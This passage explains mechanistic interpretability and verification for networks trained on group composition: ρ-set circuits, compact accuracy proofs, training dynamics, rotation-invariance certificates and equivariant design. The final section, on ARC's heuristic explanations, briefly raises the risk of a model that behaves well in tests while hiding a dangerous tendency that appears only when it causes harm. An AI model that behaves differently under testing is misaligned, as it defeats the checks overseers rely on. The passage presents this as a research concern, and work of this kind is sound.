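This circuit is exactly bi-equivariant. Changing x to gx, y to yh and z to gzh introduces sign(g) and sign(h) twice each, so they cancel. But the circuit can't identify the product by itself. S3 has three even rearrangements and three odd ones, so the circuit gives +1 to three answers and −1 to the other three. Because of this false invariance, a network made only of this circuit would obey the symmetry perfectly but could only narrow the six possible answers to three.

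### Vectors that the matrices only rearrange

The larger circuits depend on what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For S3, the vectors point to the corners of a triangle, and each of the six matrices rotates or reflects the triangle onto itself. For S4, the vectors can form a tetrahedron. For S5, the simplest useful ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each of the five positions that S5 permutes.

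Each circuit also has a fixed direction a. The component of the kth vector along a can serve as the height h(k) of place k. A complete circuit for S5 then has 25 neurons, one for each choice of places i and j, and the activity of a neuron is

ReLU( h(x⁻¹(i)) − h(y(j)) )

Here y(j) is the place to which y moves the object at j, and x⁻¹(i) is the place from which x moves an object to i. If the product xy moves an object from j to i, then y(j) = x⁻¹(i), so the heights cancel and the neuron is inactive. Stander and colleagues saw this pattern. An active neuron lowers the logit of every answer that moves j to i and slightly raises the others. The lists of numbers that do this are combinations of the entries of one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed.

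Adding up the 25 neurons gives

f(z | x, y) = constant − K · Σⱼ ReLU( h(x⁻¹(z(j))) − h(y(j)) )

with K positive. For the right answer, x⁻¹(z(j)) and y(j) are the same place for every j, so each term is zero. A wrong answer mixes up some of these places. If all the heights differ, at least one object ends up compared with a higher place than its own, and the answer pays a penalty. The total penalty depends only on the mix-up, x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which makes the circuit exactly bi-equivariant.

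For S3, suppose the heights are 1, 0 and −1. With vectors of length 1, K is 1.5. The table gives each answer's logit relative to the correct answer's, first for this circuit alone and then with the sign circuit added at a strength of 0.75.

| Mix-up in the answer | Number of answers | This circuit alone | With the sign circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the right answer) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap of two neighbouring heights | 2 | −1.5 | −3 |
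| Swap of the highest and lowest | 1 | −3 | −4.5 |
| All three places move round | 2 | −3 | −3 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers differ from the right one by a single swap, so they have the wrong sign. The sign circuit penalises such answers, which in this example doubles the right answer's lead over them.

Moving from one pair to another shifts each neuron's role to a different neuron, much as rotating a digit changes which of Network B's templates it matches. The symmetry is exact only if the neurons are exact copies in the required sense. Training doesn't guarantee this, so a proof requires measuring how far the trained weights are from that condition.

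### Compact proofs

A compact proof uses an explanation of how a network works to guarantee a lower bound on its accuracy, with less computation than running every input. Gross and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 on networks that find the largest of four numbers. A program called a verifier computes the bound from the weights and the explanation. It must return a valid bound even when the explanation is false, so nobody can raise the bound by asserting that the network is accurate.

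Two verifiers always exist. One returns 0 as a lower bound on every network's accuracy, which is valid but useless. The other runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy, which takes a lot of compute and uses no explanation of how the network works. Wu and colleagues' verifier can give a more useful bound than the first and takes less compute than the second.

1. Build an idealised network from the explanation, with exact circuits in place of the approximate ones.
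2. Find the idealised network's margin, which is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. Because this network is exactly bi-equivariant, a single run gives the margin for all pairs.
3. For each pair, calculate a limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose through its differences from the idealised one.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds the limit. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

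In the sign circuit, for example, the margin between answers of the right sign and the wrong sign is 2. Suppose training left the first neuron's output weight at 0.9 of its ideal size. For an even x and an odd y, answers of the right sign then score 0.8 instead of 1, and answers of the wrong sign score −0.8 instead of −1. The margin shrinks by 0.4, which is less than 2, so the real network still gives answers of the right sign higher scores.

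The same comparison also bounds the asymmetry in the logits. If every logit is within 0.2 of its value in an exactly bi-equivariant network, two logits that should be equal can differ by at most 0.4.

Calculating the loss exactly for each pair would take as long as running the network. The verifier therefore uses an upper limit that takes less computation and covers all 120 answers together. A logit's error is a sum over neurons of a weight error times an activity, and the sum can't exceed the Euclidean length of the vector of weight errors times that of the vector of activities. This limit can be far too high. With weight errors of 0.1 and −0.1 and activities of 3 and 3, the errors cancel and the logit is exactly right, but the limit is 0.6.

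### What the proofs found in 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 from different random starting weights, each with 128 neurons. On average, running every pair by brute force took 2.20 seconds and gave an accuracy of 100 percent, while the ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, reported that the verifier took 30 percent as long as brute force. The saving should grow with larger groups, because brute-force time rises with the cube of the group's size and the verifier's time with the square. These times exclude finding the explanation, which included a fragile clustering step that the researchers ran several times for each network, keeping the best result.

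The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks. The mean bound was 50.4 percent, but most bounds were close to either 100 percent or zero. The coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network. Its idealised networks favoured the right answers, but by margins smaller than the limit on how far the real networks could differ from them. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix account either, because it left the ReLU step unexplained.

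The explanation had two common faults in the networks with poor bounds. In some networks, the direction a differed between neurons of the same circuit, so those neurons used different heights. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In other networks, some pairs of places had no neuron.

A network with the first fault can still label every pair correctly. In the idealised circuit for S5, the right answer's penalty is zero whatever heights each neuron uses, because each neuron compares a place with itself. But the fault makes the wrong answers' penalties depend on x and y, so the logits break the symmetry, and running the network on one pair no longer gives the margin for all pairs.

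Of the 100 networks, 55 had neither fault, and their mean bound was 91.7 percent. Since 55 percent of 91.7 is 50.4, the other 45 networks contributed almost nothing to the overall mean. The 91.7 percent is slightly inflated, because the researchers looked for faults in networks that already had poor bounds. The explanation also did worse on other groups. Wu and colleagues found faults in 48 percent of the networks they trained on S4 and 78 percent of those they trained on A5, the group of even rearrangements of five objects.

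These networks were right on essentially every pair, so a weak bound doesn't mean the network is inaccurate. The explanation may be wrong, right but incomplete, or complete but paired with a loose limit like the 0.6 above, so a weak bound doesn't refute it either. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been needlessly pessimistic when they turned the coset account into a verifier. A tight bound is much more informative, because a badly wrong explanation would produce an idealised network far from the real one. Compact proofs are therefore a good complement to interventions, which can refute an explanation but often support it only weakly.

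A guarantee of accuracy also doesn't cover the network's confidence. Wu and colleagues tried to bound the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probabilities the network assigns, but got no meaningful result. The post office would need such a bound because its claim limits how far those probabilities can move.

### How training reaches these solutions

Part of this structure follows from training itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, study a similar network that squares each neuron's sum instead of applying a ReLU. They prove that, for almost every random start, each neuron ends up using a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The neuron's coefficient matrix for z also becomes proportional to the product of its matrices for x and y. Wu and colleagues had observed the same relation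 in their trained networks.

This happens because representations compete within each neuron. A representation's coefficient in one list grows at a rate equal to the product of its coefficients in the other two, while the total size of each list stays fixed. Suppose one representation has a size of 0.3 in all three lists, another has 0.2, and both are well aligned. Their growth rates are 0.09 and 0.04, so the larger one also grows faster in proportion to its size, and the fixed total forces the smaller one to shrink. For groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, He and colleagues prove that every representation except the one with the initial advantage decays exponentially.

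For these groups they also prove that a wide enough network gets every pair right. In the cases they treat most fully, such as addition modulo an odd number, the logits approach, apart from a constant, 2 for the right answer g₁ + g₂ and 1 for each of the doubles g₁ + g₁ and g₂ + g₂.

This pattern breaks the symmetry. For 5 + 8 modulo 113, the answer 13 gets a logit of 2, while 10 and 16 get 1. Moving one unit from the 8 to the 5 gives 6 + 7, where 13 still gets 2 but the smaller peaks move to 12 and 14. The shift changes the logits but not the predicted label, as in the "pizza" networks. Training can therefore reach perfect accuracy on a perfectly symmetric task without making the network's logits symmetric.

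The theorems cover networks trained on the complete table, so they don't explain why a network gets unseen pairs right. They describe a simplified loss that stays close to the real one only for a limited time. For groups in which order matters, the evidence for perfect accuracy comes from experiments. The theorems also cover each neuron separately, whereas the faults Wu and colleagues found were in how the neurons fit together.

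The two groups also disagree about which representations networks learn most often. He and colleagues found that neurons more often learn high-dimensional representations, because these start with larger coefficients. Wu and colleagues note that the frequencies Chughtai and colleagues measured correlate with the size of the smallest ρ-set. S5 has two four-dimensional representations, and the one learned more often needs 25 neurons for a complete circuit, while the other needs 100. The different activation functions may explain the disagreement, since a ReLU circuit needs neurons for all the pairs in its ρ-set, but neither paper tests this. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the representations learned vary with the random seed and that researchers still discover them only after training. A tester therefore has to find the explanation again for each network.

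### Covering every angle

A program can prove that a network gives an image the same label at every angle in a range. It replaces each pixel with an interval that contains every value the pixel takes as the image turns through the range. It then passes these intervals through the network, computing lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value. If the lower bound on the original label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no angle in the range changes the label. Grid search can't prove this because it doesn't test the angles between grid points.

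The intervals usually make the network look less stable than it is. Suppose a small turn moves ink from one pixel to its neighbour, giving them values of t and 1 − t, with t between 0 and 0.1. The total ink is always 1. The intervals are 0 to 0.1 and 0.9 to 1, and adding them gives a total between 0.9 and 1.1, because the calculation treats the two pixels as independent. If Network C outputs 8 when the total exceeds 1.08, the program can't certify it, even though the network's answer never changes.

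Cutting the range in half helps. The total lies between 0.95 and 1.05 for t between 0 and 0.05, and also for t between 0.05 and 0.1. It is therefore below 1.08 on both halves, which certifies the full range. Another remedy is to keep each pixel as a formula in t. The two formulas add up to exactly 1, so the range doesn't need to be split.

This kind of certificate covers all the angles but only one image, or a small neighbourhood of images if the program widens the intervals. It applies to the rotation as the software performs it, including any blur from interpolation.

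### Comparing two runs

The post office needs a claim about all images in its domain, and the claim compares the network's outputs on x and gx. Most verification programs bound the output of a single run, so a tester can join two copies of the network into one ordinary network with a single input, x. The first copy receives x, the second receives the same pixels in their turned positions, and the last step subtracts one output from the other. The program then has to prove that the difference stays between −0.02 and 0.02 for every image in the domain.

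Joining the copies makes the problem harder. An exact proof may have to check every combination of states for the neurons that could be either active or silent. Twenty such neurons have about a million combinations, and the 40 in the doubled network have about a trillion. A program can rule out many combinations by bounding the outputs first, but the number of these neurons still limits the size of network it can handle.

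Tracking the difference between the copies from the start can give a tighter bound. Suppose Network B's scores lie between 0 and 25 for all the images in question. Bounding the two copies separately shows only that their scores differ by at most 25. Comparing the templates first leaves only the stray weight, so the scores can differ by at most 5. This is the limit from the beginning of this section, and the 8 with the speck reaches it.

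The tester also has to specify which inputs the proof covers, which is hard because "a scan of one handwritten digit" has no mathematical definition. If the tester allows every combination of pixel values, the proof has to cover random noise and pictures of other objects, and it may fail because of images that would never appear in the mail. Allowing only small changes to known scans leaves out handwriting that differs more from them. The ranges for pen thickness, slant and specks used in the search for counterexamples are a reasonable compromise, but what the proof shows about real mail then depends on how well those ranges describe it.

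When a program fails to prove that a network obeys the symmetry, it may have found two rotations of an image that get different probabilities, which shows that the network doesn't obey the symmetry. Or the program may have run out of time or precision, in which case the tester has learned nothing about whether it does.

### Symmetry by design

Weight tying avoids most of these problems because the proof doesn't depend on the values of the weights. If every layer is equivariant and the last step is invariant, the whole network is invariant. The proof is equally short however many weights the network has, and it also covers inputs that nobody can describe in advance.

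A single layer can break the symmetry of the whole network. Many image networks save time by keeping only every second value in a row. If the row is 0, 1, 0, 1, this keeps 0 and 0. After a shift by one place, the row is 1, 0, 1, 0, and the layer keeps 1 and 1. The network may still be invariant to shifts by two places, but its designers intended it to be invariant to any shift. One can quickly check for such mistakes by giving the network random weights and comparing its outputs for x and gx. The proof should hold for any weights, so a difference beyond rounding error means there is a mistake in the design or the code.

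A tester can use the orbit average on an existing network if the software performs the group's action exactly. Each input takes one run per group element, which means 120 runs for the orderings of five objects and more than 3.6 million for ten. With ten objects, the tester would have to average over a random sample of the orderings, which would no longer guarantee exact symmetry.

Neither method shows that the network is right, so the tester still has to check its accuracy and look for false invariances.

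In special architectures, we can also infer the mechanism from the behaviour. *Math for AI safety* describes networks on finite groups whose weights are determined by the function they compute, up to a change of basis at each neuron. Proving that such a network's outputs obey the symmetry would therefore reveal a great deal about how it computes them. In ordinary networks this inference can fail, as Network B with perfect templates shows.

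### Explanations weaker than proofs

A proof has to allow for the worst case, which is often far from the typical one. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute an error of 0.01 to the difference between two logits. The errors add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are independent and random. If the right answer leads by 0.5, a proof that allows for the worst case fails, even though the total error would have to be five times its typical size to change the label.

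The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, hopes to make this second kind of reasoning precise. Mathematicians already use it informally. For example, it gives them good reason to believe that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, although nobody has proved it. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If primes occurred independently of each other, about one number in 190 would begin such a pair, before a correction for shared divisors. This fraction falls so slowly for larger numbers that the expected count of pairs grows without limit.

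ARC hopes that every striking regularity has an explanation of this kind, not much longer than a statement of the regularity. A computer could then search for the explanation of a network's behaviour while the network trains. People might not be able to read the result, but other programs could use it to estimate the chance of a rare failure or to notice when the network gives its usual answer for a different reason. For a symmetry, such an explanation might give a believable failure rate where a compact proof gives a bound of zero. Its weakness is that it assumes errors are independent, so it could miss a fault like Network B's, which occurs because a particular speck meets a particular weight.

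Some regularities, however, have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training data. An explanation of the network has to take this co-occurrence as a brute fact, because its causes lie in American politics and the weights contain only the result.

Once brute facts are allowed, someone has to decide which regularities count as brute facts. If the rule is too strict, the search wastes effort looking for deeper reasons behind facts that have none. If it is too loose, the search could accept "the model behaves well in tests" as another brute fact about the data, even though that is the behaviour ARC most wants to explain. ARC suggests that the search could learn which regularities to accept, much as training already determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from a general rule. But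 training favours whatever improves performance, and a dangerous tendency might not affect performance until it causes harm.

The same question arises on a small scale with the digits. A network can only learn from the data that a certain shape means "seven", because that is a convention. It may recognize the shape upside down because it learned one rule about rotation, or it may have learned this as one of 36 separate facts because the training labels happened to agree.
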